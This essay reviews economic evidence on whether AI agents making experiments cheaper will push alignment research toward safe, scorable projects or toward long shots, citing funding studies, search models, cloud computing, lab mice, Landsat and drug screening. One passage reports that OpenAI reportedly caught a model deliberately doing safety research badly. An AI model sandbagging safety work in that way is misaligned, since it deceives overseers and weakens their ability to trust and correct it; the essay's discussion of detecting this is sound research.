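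Bhattacharya and Packalen have argued that science moved toward incremental work because citation counts became the main measure of success. This fits a study that Franzoni and Veugelers discuss, which found that papers combining previously unconnected fields were more likely to end up among the most cited, but took longer to get there and appeared in less prestigious journals. A scientist who needs a job in two years may not be able to wait for those citations.

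Franzoni and Veugelers also collect evidence from funders. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded, a 7–9% reduction relative to the average success rate of 21.4%. At the NIH, grants whose early results showed more risk-taking were 4–9.5% less likely to be renewed. Among young scientists who applied to the European Research Council, those who were turned down but could apply again later produced less novel work.

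Penalties of that size seem too small to explain why anyone would avoid a project with a large expected benefit. They may still add up over a career, since a researcher applies for funding many times and may learn from each rejection to propose something safer. Caution can also spread without anyone choosing it. In the simulations of *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), successful laboratories produce more successors, who copy their approach, and safe science often prevails unless risky successes are rewarded much more than safe ones.

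### What alignment research rewards

These penalties may be larger or smaller for alignment researchers, who depend on a different mix of companies, charities and public institutes. Some funders ask for long shots. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, invited proposals for $40 million of technical AI safety research, and one of its 21 topics was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". A grant tied to a moonshot can encourage risk more than the general grants in Carnehl and Schneider's model, because the researcher can't take the money and choose a safer question, though she still has to find her next grant if the moonshot fails.

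Agents might also change what funders think is worth paying for. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), which draws partly on evidence from inside the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends that funders stop paying for the capacity to carry out experiments and pay for people who can turn vague worries into precise questions or judge which directions matter. Three of the five agendas it considers reportedly still lack the right precise questions. Africa also relays a view that the field would benefit from ambitious bets at a smaller scale.

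This advice would move money toward work that agents can't easily do, much of which is speculative. It would also favour senior researchers with a reputation for good judgement. That might help speculative work, since the European Research Council's panels penalised novelty less when it came from established scientists or from young ones at leading institutions. But an unknown researcher with an odd idea could find it harder to get funding, even if testing the idea costs little.

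Fellowships and conferences probably favour less speculative projects. Many people enter alignment through fellowships that last about three months, and they need a result to show by the end. A paper at a machine learning conference is an obvious goal. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how such a conference could change if papers became easy to write. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between reading carefully and judging quickly from surface signs of quality. If quick reviewing favours papers designed for acceptance, more authors will write them, and if this adds to reviewers' workload, more reviewers will judge quickly.

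A change in costs can change which kind of paper an author is better off writing. For example, suppose an accepted paper is worth 100 to its author, careful reviewers accept exploratory papers 10 percentage points more often than safe ones, and quick reviewers accept safe papers 10 points more often. If an exploratory paper costs 2 more to produce, the author does better with a safe paper once more than 40% of reviews are quick. If agents lower the cost of safe papers until the difference is 6, that threshold falls to 20%.

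Liu and colleagues use illustrative numbers and don't claim to predict what any real conference will do. The danger also depends on which kind of work agents make cheaper. If agents cut the cost of exploratory work more than the cost of other work, the threshold moves the other way.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer some projects over others. Africa reports that Anthropic likes research that scales, such as ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a strong model. This approach leaves room for more failures, but it favours ideas that researchers can test on weak models.

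### When a failure costs only a week

The main reply to this view is that cheap experiments make failure less harmful to researchers. In a field where people depend on one grant after another, a year of failed work can end a career, but hardly anyone will notice if a project fails after a week.

In the example with project B, the researcher lost 0.5 for each failure. If that was the penalty for a wasted year, and it shrinks in proportion to the time lost, she loses about 0.01 for a failed week. B then brings her 0.39 on average before the cost of the test, so it is worth trying if the test is cheap. She could also try 50 independent projects like B in a year, with a 64% chance of at least one success. When she applies for her next grant, she can describe the success and leave out most of the failures.

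Funders could take advantage of this by funding projects in stages, as venture capitalists do, and giving more money to those that pass an early test. Franzoni and Veugelers think staged funding suits projects that can start small and produce quick results. They consider such projects the exception in the natural sciences, where equipment is often expensive. Alignment experiments that agents can finish in 48 hours are much better suited to staged funding.

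Agents might also ease the problem that Gross and Bergstrom describe. An agent's code, logs and results show what it tried, so a funder could check that a failed project involved real work. The researcher's own thinking would remain harder to see, and much of the effort in an agenda without a precise question goes into that thinking.

Some long shots can't be split into week-long projects, however. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and the reviewers advised dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. He needed four years to gather strong evidence that the method could work, and it later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. A mathematical theory of agency may take even longer, and a week of failed attempts would be very little evidence that the theory is wrong.

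A milder penalty for failure also doesn't make long shots as good for a career as safe projects. In the time a researcher takes to test 50 projects like B, a colleague could test 50 like A. The researcher can expect one success, worth 20 to her career, while her colleague can expect 25 successes worth 10 each, or 250 in total. If employers and funders count results, she would do better to choose projects like A, however little a failure sets her back.

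But once anyone with agents can produce 25 modest results in a year, one more will probably impress nobody, and a rare important result could help a career much more than it does now. That would happen only if the people who hire and fund alignment researchers could recognise important results.

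## The view that cheap experiments favour what can be scored

People recognise a result most easily when it comes with a number, and agents save the most labour on work that can be scored numerically. On this view, effort will therefore move toward tasks whose outcomes can be graded and away from conceptual work. The experiments that get cheaper will mostly be those that were already fairly safe bets.

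Weitzman's search model shows how this could happen. Suppose project A has a 50% chance of yielding 10 and project B has a 2% chance of yielding 100. If each test costs 1.85, their reservation values are 6.3 and 7.5, so the researcher tests B first. Now suppose that only A has a benchmark, and that agents cut the cost of testing A by 90% but not the cost of testing B. A's reservation value rises to 9.63, so the researcher tests A first and tests B only if A fails, which lowers B's chance of being tested from 100% to 50%.

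The example is fragile, though. A's reservation value can never exceed 10, so a 3% fall in the cost of testing B would put B first again, even if testing A were free. A saving that small is plausible, because agents can write code for vague projects too.

The view is stronger if the benefits of different results add up and the team has a fixed budget. At the old prices, projects like A return an average of 2.7 per unit spent, and projects like B return 1.1. After A's cost falls, the figures are 27 and 1.1. As long as the team has more projects like A to run, a small saving on B does not make B the better choice.

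### What a number leaves out

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" work can be graded by its outcome, and includes making a model less sycophantic or less prone to cheat on its tasks. A second group resembles ordinary science. It has no single score, but researchers can check an interpretation against other data and run new experiments. One example is the discovery that a model trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways.

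Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle in time, so people can only think and argue about them. Carlsmith's examples include definitions of agency, early proposals for supervising AI through debate, and overall safety strategies. The label depends on the available evidence, not on how deep the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count because people could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks humans have a good record of judging ordinary science but a weak record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements last for generations.

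Many of alignment's long shots are conceptual, including most of agent foundations. A long shot with a good metric would escape the problem.

Even experimental work has a conceptual step. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although researchers currently do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. Agents could learn to do the rest of an experiment without learning to choose what it should measure.

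Cotton-Barratt concludes that people needn't hurry to automate empirical alignment research, because that research takes much the same skills as AI capabilities research, which companies are already automating. He thinks they should work instead on what automated alignment research will lack, above all better metrics for agents to optimise. He also favours supporting conceptual research, for example with training data, software that gets more out of existing models, and benchmarks of conceptual skill.

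This advice would move people away from the work that agents do best. If experiments become abundant, a good measure becomes more valuable because agents can use it thousands of times. So even if automation speeds up experiments more than conceptual work and draws most activity towards them, it could raise demand for at least one kind of conceptual work, designing measures.

Researchers already choose some problems partly because progress on them can be measured. Anthropic had its agents work on known alignment failures partly because many of them have public benchmarks, unlike problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. *Takes on Automating Alignment* recommends looking for alignment tasks that agents can hill-climb, or tasks where progress would help alignment indirectly. Both choices make sense for anyone trying out a new tool, so they are weak evidence of a lasting shift.

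Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes that people have to adapt them to each model, because more capable models find the old tasks too easy. Its tests also don't establish whether an improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks. A team that wants its agents to keep running useful experiments will have to keep rebuilding its measures.

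### When the missing step is a concept

Some people on alignment forums expect easier experiments to add little, because the field doesn't yet know what to measure. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives an example from neuroscience. Some sources put the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters at about 1 millisecond, and others at 10. Repeating the experiments behind these figures would confirm both. The commenter thinks the shorter time is actually how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. A researcher who only ran more experiments might conclude that biology is messy and never find the mistake.

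Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests the explanation, an experiment could probably test it. The commenter objected that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something important, but if the AI says the paper looks fine, the person has nothing to check and can't tell whether the AI has overlooked the same thing. Carlsmith sees this as a general difficulty in getting good suggestions out of AI, which would slow capabilities research too.

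They disagree partly about how much alignment needs ideas that nobody can test. Carlsmith points out that rockets and nuclear reactors also required deep understanding, and doubts that much of it came from research that neither experiments nor mathematics could check. But engineers could learn from rockets that exploded, while the decisive test of a very powerful AI system may come too late for researchers to learn from it.

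Wei Dai makes a more worrying argument in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025). Company leaders and governments probably won't deploy an AI system while it has a safety problem they understand. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment closer, even if other problems remain that they can't see. Dai concludes that work on the most obvious problems may have little value or even do harm.

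An alignment problem that has a well-known benchmark is very obvious. If agents fixed only the problems that have benchmarks, leaders might see good scores and go ahead while other problems remained unsolved. This argument assumes that the leaders would otherwise have waited, which is doubtful when companies are competing. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that exposed a neglected problem would be very useful.

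### Working to the AI

Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, gives another reason researchers might narrow their work. AI changes the value of a discovery without changing the cost of making it.

The model builds on Carnehl and Schneider's line of questions, where an answer at distance d from existing knowledge is worth d − d²/(6q). The second term is the loss from having to guess the answers in between. Gans adds an AI tool that fills in all those answers perfectly if the known answers on either side are no further apart than the tool's range, X. The tool can't go beyond the last known answer, so from drug trials at 10 and 50 milligrams it might predict the effect of 30, but not of 100.

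If a researcher makes a discovery within the tool's range, nobody has to guess, and the discovery is worth the full d. One step outside the range, the tool is no help and the value drops back to d − d²/(6q). She can therefore stay close enough for the tool to work, or go as far as she would have gone without it. With q set to 1, solving for her choice at the three prices used earlier gives:

| Price of searching (η) | Distance without AI | Range at which she starts working to the AI |
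|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.18 | 1.02 |
| 0.069 | 2.69 | 1.33 |
| 0.0057 | 2.94 | 1.47 |

In the middle row, she ignores any tool with a range below 1.33. When the range reaches 1.33, she cuts her distance by about half, from 2.69 to 1.33, to fit it. Her distance then grows with the tool's range, and she goes further than she would have alone only once the range exceeds 2.69.

Gans says this narrowing happens only when research is cheap enough, but the model's equations imply that it can happen at any price. If the tool's range falls just short of the distance a researcher prefers, she can go slightly less far and remove all the guesswork, which always leaves her better off.

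Narrower research isn't necessarily worse here. The researcher's results are more useful and she searches more thoroughly, so her chance of success in the first row rises from 50% to about 63%. Gans calls this an efficiency gain. But a funder who cares about later discoveries would want her to keep working further from existing knowledge until the tool has improved somewhat more. The tool also makes some moonshots more valuable. If a discovery lies up to twice the tool's range from existing knowledge, one more answer halfway between them lets the tool cover the whole gap.

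In this model, people who apply research use the AI, whereas alignment agents mostly work for people who do research. Another version of Gans's paper also covers AI used by researchers, where it lowers the cost of research inside established areas and encourages scientists to fill gaps in them. That is closer to what this view predicts for alignment, though "established" and "easy to score" aren't quite the same.

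### The pull of a good-enough result

Published results can also discourage people from looking further. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) named their model after the joke about searching for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.

In their numerical example, five researchers face five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Every researcher picks one project in each of two rounds, and after the first round they all see what the chosen projects are worth. Several researchers can pick the same project without reducing its value.

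If they know nothing at the start, they spread out, and there is a 67% chance that somebody finds a 15. Each earns about 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

Suppose they learn beforehand that one project is worth 6. Anyone who picks it twice earns 12. A researcher who explores alone earns 3.6 on average in the first round and 7.8 in the second, for a total of 11.4. So everyone picks the project worth 6, and nobody finds one worth 15. They would have earned more, about 13.5 each, if they had instead learned that one project was worthless, because they would have explored the other four.

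A lone explorer would lose only 0.6 on average, and her discovery would bring the other four researchers an average of 1.8 each. She has no reason to count their gains, so accurate information leaves them all worse off.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in mountains. Showing players a medium-value gem lowered the share of hidden mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points. Their groups were also 56% less likely to find the best gem and earned about 5% less. Showing players a low-value gem had no significant effect.

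Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players could profit from each mountain, exploration fell by only about 20 points, and when only one could, the effect disappeared. Alignment is probably closer to the version without competition, since one company's use of a safety method doesn't stop others from using it.

The researchers found a similar pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. For diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene by 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than for diseases where early results had all been poor. Scientists studying Tangier disease found a moderate link to one gene in 1982 and concentrated on it. They did not find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999.

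Diseases with a promising early gene may differ from other diseases in ways that also affect later progress. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have it too. Scientists therefore studied those genes earlier, and whether the genes were important for a given disease was partly luck. This comparison supported the main result.

An alignment leaderboard could have the same effect. Once a method scores reasonably well, each researcher may prefer to improve it and let somebody else try something strange. But faster experiments allow more rounds, and with three rounds instead of two, even a lone explorer would come out ahead because she would have longer to use what she found. A company that controlled all five researchers would send four of them exploring and earn about 77 in total, compared with 60 if they all took the known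 project. A lab with many agents can do the same if it rewards them for what the group finds.

### Can cheap experiments help with the rest?

Carlsmith isn't sure that conceptual research will be much harder to automate. He worries most about evaluating it, and hopes that a great deal of experimental work would help. Agents could run experiments on how to judge research that people struggle to evaluate. For example, they could train a model without recent string theory results and test whether physicists from other fields can recover those results with its help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help readers find them.

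Researchers can score these experiments numerically because the right answer is known. If these experiments worked, a shift toward scorable research would later make conceptual research easier to check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans won't require major untestable advances, but expects that safely building superintelligence will.

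The hope depends on methods that work for string theory also working for questions with no known answer. Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors on such questions may go unnoticed. The hope also depends on somebody choosing these experiments over easier ones. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that institutional capacity limits automated alignment research more than model ability does.

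Another reply is to score more of the field. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls for a large benchmark of safety research tasks. Small ones exist, such as AuditBench, which tests methods for auditing a model's alignment, but none covers the whole field. A large benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which model, and might persuade AI companies to compete on safety research. It could also reveal models that deliberately do safety research badly, as OpenAI reportedly caught GPT-6 Astra doing.

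frmsaul doesn't expect a benchmark to cover everything. People would still have to choose the metrics, and it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A popular benchmark might also direct companies toward whatever it happened to include. That seems an acceptable price if the alternative is that companies measure only capabilities, but it makes the choice of tasks important. A few tasks from neglected agendas could do more for variety than another hundred on resisting jailbreaks.

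### Mathematics as an exception

Theory could be easier to automate than this view assumes. A computer can check a formal proof, so proving a precisely stated theorem is outcome-gradable even if the theorem belongs to a very speculative agenda. One of frmsaul's examples of a scorable task is an "ARC-like" white-box challenge. The name probably refers to the Alignment Research Center, which works on predicting a model's behaviour from its internal structure. Such a challenge would make part of a theoretical agenda scorable.

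In March 2026, Africa estimated that well-defined theoretical work would be automated 6–12 months later than machine learning experiments. The gap was already closing quickly. The best model's score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months. AI has become much better at mathematics since, so the lag has probably gone for proofs.

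Automation could matter a lot to small agendas. Three people working on a mathematical theory of aligned agents can pursue only a few conjectures at a time. If AI agents attempted the proofs, the researchers could drop false conjectures sooner and spend more time deciding what to prove next.

Turning a vague worry into a precise question is still the difficult part. A correct theorem about deception, for example, is of little use if its definition of deception leaves out the dangerous cases. Africa thought that AI might double the speed of formulating such questions, but expected no larger change within 18 months.

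Examples from alignment theory are scarce. *Automated alignment research abductively* discusses several papers, including one that treats disagreement between debating AI systems as a sign that an expert should audit the answer, and models how much auditing is worthwhile. Another paper offers a test for when developers should stop training a model on more comparisons between answers and fix something else. The post lists assumptions in the papers that don't hold and conclusions that don't follow, though the ideas sound useful. Agents can apparently produce theory easily, but a person who knows the subject still has to find the errors.

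### Which kind of AI researchers have now

Nobody has measured the range of today's agents in Gans's sense, so deciding which case they fit takes some guesswork. For known failures with good benchmarks, agents look like the moderate tool. They are too useful to ignore, and a researcher who wants their help does best to pick a problem they can finish. In mathematics, they may already be the strong tool, because a theorist can state a distant conjecture and let them attempt it. For choosing definitions and threat models, they are closer to the weak tool.

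If that is right, the move toward scorable work should be strongest in experimental alignment research, and it may not last. In the table above, a researcher starts choosing projects within the AI's range when that range is about half her preferred distance. The range then has to roughly double before she returns to her preferred distance. If that took a year, the narrowing would end within the year, but if it took three, it would last for all the time that Hobbhahn thinks alignment may have.

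Gans's tool, however, is always right within its range, and everyone knows where that range ends. Alignment researchers can't count on either of these with AI agents. They may keep to problems with a clear score long after agents could have helped with harder ones, because they can't tell whether the help is any good.

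## What happened when experiments became cheaper in other fields

The price of an experiment has already fallen sharply in other fields, and how researchers there responded helps test all three views. Economists call a sudden fall in the price of a research step a cost shock. They learn most from a cost shock that lowers the price for some researchers but not for others doing similar work.

### Cheaper start-ups and the option to abandon

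Before 2006, the founders of an internet company had to buy servers, storage and networking equipment before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. Amazon Web Services then began renting out computing capacity in small amounts. Renting saved a company money at the start, when it would probably fail, but not once it was large, because renting cost more per unit than owning. Dropbox, which started in 2007, moved its files off Amazon's machines once it was big enough.

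Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied how investors responded when experiments became cheaper. Venture capitalists fund start-ups in stages, so the first round works as an experiment, and they can abandon the company if the results are bad.

In their example, a start-up needs $4 million to reach its second round and has a 20% chance of showing promise by then. If it does, another $10 million buys a 40% chance of a sale for $100 million. A promising company is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 − 10, or $30 million, just before the second round. In general, the first round is worth funding if the chance of showing promise is at least

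X / (sV − Y)

Here X and Y are the costs of the two rounds, V is the final payoff, and s is the chance of success after a promising first round. With X at $4 million, the lowest acceptable chance of a promising first round is 4/30, or 13.3%. If renting computers cuts X to $2 million, that threshold drops to 6.7%. Investors would then fund a start-up with a 10% chance of showing promise, which they would have turned down at $4 million, even though they expect to abandon nine out of ten such start-ups.

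This works only if the investor learns something from the first round. The start-up with a 20% chance of showing promise has an 8% chance of a sale overall. If she learned nothing, she would have to pay $10 million for an 8% chance of a $100 million sale. She would refuse, so even a free first round would be pointless.

Cloud computing helped some industries much more than others, and Ewens and colleagues used this difference to separate its effect from everything else that changed around 2006. They searched company descriptions for the words "online", "e-commerce", "hosting" and "web". Before 2006, at least one of these appeared for 53% of companies in consumer information services and for none in biopharmaceuticals. They counted eight industries as affected and compared them with the rest. The sorting was rough, with software counted as affected although only 7% of its companies used any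 of the words. Including companies that gained little would make the measured effects too small.

The data cover 8,961 American start-ups first funded between 2002 and 2010. In the affected industries, first rounds shrank by about 20% relative to other industries, while companies that survived at least three years raised as much in total as before. The number of newly funded companies rose from about 375 a year to over 700, compared with a rise from 350 to 450 elsewhere. Investors also abandoned more of these companies and supervised them less, a strategy that people in the industry call "spray and pray". Those active before 2006 became about 21% less likely to take a board seat, because they had more companies to look after and no more time.

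The extra start-ups might have been long shots or just bad, since cheaper experiments make both worth funding. To tell them apart, Ewens and colleagues looked at how much a company's valuation rose between rounds. Investors expect little from a long shot, so a good first result raises its valuation more. In the example, the valuation rises fivefold for a start-up that had a 20% chance of showing promise and tenfold for one that had a 10% chance.

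Start-ups in the affected industries failed more often after 2006, but when they got a second round, their valuations rose 15–20% more than those of comparable start-ups elsewhere. Successful ones also sold for more relative to the money they had raised. Their founders were younger on average, and fewer had started a company before. Only 1,066 companies in the data have a recorded change in valuation, so the evidence on valuations is more limited than the rest. Still, the larger rise in valuations would be hard to explain if investors had merely lowered their standards.

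Companies with slow or expensive first tests gained much less. The unaffected industries, including drugs, energy and semiconductors, received more first investments than before, and Ewens and colleagues found no sign that money had moved away from them. But their share of newly funded companies fell from roughly 48% to 39%. Investors funded more long shots, and most of the increase went to ideas they could test quickly and cheaply. This supports both the first view and the third.

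The new strategy also left inexperienced founders with less guidance. Accelerators, which offer short training programmes to groups of start-ups, provided some of the missing guidance. The first opened in 2005, and later estimates of their number range from 300 to over 2,000. Alignment research may need similar programmes if agents let many more people run experiments while the number of experienced supervisors stays the same.

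### Mice, satellite images and newcomers

Venture capitalists own part of every company they fund, so a rare success can pay for many failures. Academics have no such stake in their projects. Two studies looked at how academics responded when research materials became easier to get.

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. To use these mice, researchers were supposed to sign a licence that required annual progress reports and gave DuPont a claim on revenue from any resulting product. Making a new mouse instead took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these terms with a simple form and a small fee for academic researchers.

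*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared these mice with others whose availability didn't change. Most of the comparison mice were knock-out mice, which were based on Mario Capecchi's work on altering chosen genes. The University of Utah held a patent on them but never enforced it. The study measured use of the mice by tracking citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse, because biologists normally cite that paper when they use the mouse.

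After the agreements, annual citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose by 30% relative to the others. Most of the growth came from senior authors who had never cited the mouse before, whose citations rose by 38%. Citations by returning authors rose by 13%, which could have been chance. The number of keywords that had never appeared in connection with the mouse rose by 26%, and by 41% in later years, while familiar keywords didn't become more common. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, as it might have if inventors had relied on strong patents.

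The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains why a high upfront cost favours familiar work. A laboratory with an established line of research already has the mice it needs, while one with an unconventional idea has to pay a large sum for an experiment that may lead nowhere. Weitzman's model also implies that a high cost per test does the most to discourage projects that are unlikely to succeed.

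Researchers responded differently depending on which obstacle an agreement removed. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, and after the agreement, citations to them in basic research journals more than doubled while applied citations didn't change. Onco mice had been available from a non-profit supplier, but anyone who used them for applied work risked a legal claim. After their agreement, applied citations rose by 57% and basic ones didn't change significantly. The sample contains only 28 Cre-lox mice and 102 Onco mice, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of a lower price from that of fewer legal restrictions.

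Satellite images became cheaper in a similar way. The Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985, the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and banned sharing. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed about six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

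*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) measures the effect by comparing places that had many good satellite images before 1985 with places that had few because of cloud cover and technical faults. Easier access to the images should help research on the well-photographed places most. Publications about those places rose about threefold relative to the others, and highly cited publications rose about sixfold.

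Scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked universities increased their output most. Papers by people who were new to Landsat covered 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had studied, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one experienced user. The newcomers' papers were more numerous, but each one was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. They also introduced more new words, 2.49 per paper compared with 1.73. One set of new words concerned a freshwater snail that spreads disease in parts of China, a subject Western scientists might well have ignored.

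Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that easier access brought in these newcomers and made the research more varied. But in a footnote they call their diversity estimates descriptive rather than causal, because these don't rely on the comparison between well-photographed places and others. Science was growing quickly in China and elsewhere during the same years, so some of the newcomers might have started using satellite images anyway. The images became completely free in 2008, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads rose substantially and scientific and practical uses spread rapidly.

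Neither study shows that academics took on projects that were more likely to fail. A scientist who applies a proven satellite method to an unstudied river delta will probably get a result. Using a familiar mouse in a new field may be riskier, but a new keyword doesn't show how likely the experiment was to fail. The two studies are good evidence that easier access brings in new people and subjects, but much weaker evidence about whether it leads to riskier projects.

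### Far more drug tests, but not more drugs

The cost of experiments fell even more for drug companies. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. High-throughput screening, in which machines test huge collections of molecules against a biological target, later cut the cost of testing a collection by a factor of ten. Yet the cost of developing each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Drug candidates also fail in human trials more often than in the 1970s.

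*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests that tests of drug candidates became cheaper but worse at picking good drugs. It focuses on predictive validity, the correlation between a candidate's score on a test and how well it works in patients. A perfect test has a correlation of 1, and a useless one has 0.

In their model, candidates' test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve. A company keeps the candidates with the highest scores, and screening more candidates lets it be choosier. Suppose that 1% of all candidates are good enough to become drugs. Solving the model for three tests and three amounts of screening gives the share of chosen candidates that are good:

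| Correlation with results in patients | Best 1 in 1,000 chosen | Best 1 in 10,000 chosen | Best 1 in 100,000 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

A company that screens 1,000 candidates for each one it chooses, using a test with a correlation of 0.5, is right 23% of the time. If it switches to a test that is ten times faster but has a correlation of 0.4, it is right only 21% of the time, because the small loss in validity more than cancels the tenfold gain in volume. With a correlation of 0.1, even screening a hundred times as many candidates barely helps. Scannell and Bosley doubt that most people in drug discovery would notice a 0.1 difference in correlation, though everyone would notice a test that ran ten times faster.

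Using several mediocre tests in a row doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, 10% of candidates are good, and each test passes only those in the top 10% of scores. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, a company that screens 1,000 candidates finds about 71 of the 100 good ones, or one for every 14 screened. With two tests that correlate at 0.7 with each other and with the outcome, it finds about 30, or one in 33. With three tests at 0.6, it finds about 14, or one in 70.

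Adding a second test can even make the choices worse if it mostly agrees with the first and does little to predict results in patients. Agreement between two laboratory tests is therefore a poor reason to trust either.

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that tests became less valid, even as biology advanced, because researchers stop needing the good ones. A test that predicts results in patients leads to a treatment, and researchers then move on to diseases that still lack one, often because the tests for them are poor. Managers may make this worse, since they can easily count the molecules a laboratory screens but can only guess at a test's validity. The usual method of valuing drug projects has a similar weakness. According to *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025), it is insensitive to the quality of the decisions made at each step.

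The arithmetic is correct given the model's assumptions, but the history is harder to establish. Nobody measured the validity of most old tests, and companies can't give thousands of rejected molecules to patients to find out. New drugs also have to compete with good existing ones, which lowers the return on research even if the tests are as good as ever. Drug approvals picked up from about 2012, and Scannell and Bosley credit better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with clear genetic causes, which fits their explanation.

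Scannell has since applied the argument to AI, saying in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that feeding it data from poor biological models only produces more wrong answers per second. The drug study doesn't show that companies became more cautious, and they may well have tested stranger molecules than before. The lesson is that trying more long shots achieves little if the test can't pick out the few that work.

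### How far alignment resembles these cases

Research on mice and satellite images broadened after their owners both lowered prices and lifted restrictions. In alignment research, anyone with a modest budget can rent agents and run experiments on models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are public. But companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can't freely retrain those models or study their internal workings. Even if agents make her labour cheaper, an outsider still needs permission for such experiments, much as a biologist who wanted a Cre-lox mouse did in 1997.

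If agents bring people from other disciplines into alignment research, the field might gain subjects that its current members would never have chosen, as happened with Landsat. That is less likely if established teams use agents to do more of their own work. Agents don't take the place of these newcomers, because an agent has no local problem that it cares about.

In the cloud study, investors who were active before 2006 also began funding more long shots, which offers some hope for established teams. But these investors were choosing among companies that other people had thought of and founded, and they owned part of every success. The best evidence that cheap experiments lead to more long shots therefore comes from people who already had a strong financial reason to back them, as we would expect if incentives matter more than costs.

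The biggest doubt is whether an early alignment test is more like a start-up's first customers or a drug company's laboratory screen. Customers who keep using a product are direct evidence that people want it. Alignment researchers usually start with a small model or a benchmark, and it is often unclear how well the results predict a much stronger model's behaviour. The answer probably differs between agendas. A few days of testing can clearly show that a method meant to make today's models both safer and more capable doesn't work, but can't show that for a mathematical theory of agency. If alignment follows the pattern in the cloud study, cheap experiments will bring many more long shots that can fail quickly, and slow theoretical work will make up a smaller share of the field even if nobody stops doing it.

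## Whether AI has widened or narrowed the range of science so far

AI has already caused a sudden drop in costs in one field, the study of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Until 2021, biologists usually had to find that shape by experiment, for example by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. One structure could take months or years and cost about $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, together with about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, anyone could download predictions for over 200 million proteins for free.

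Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, explain why AlphaFold2 is an unusually clean test of how AI affects research. It came out early enough to leave several years of data, and it is clear which task it automates, which is hard to say of a chatbot. It also took biologists by surprise, so few laboratories could have changed their plans in advance. Up to 2016, the winning team's average score in a blind contest held every two years rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. DeepMind's first version reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges consider as good as an experiment.

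### People who use structures looked further afield

Only about 7% of the roughly 570,000 well-documented proteins in Hill and Stein's data had an experimental structure. AlphaFold2 added little to what biologists knew about the shapes of that 7%, but it gave them a first structure for most of the others. Hill and Stein therefore compared how the number of papers about each group changed, leaving out papers that reported new structures. After AlphaFold2, basic research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one.

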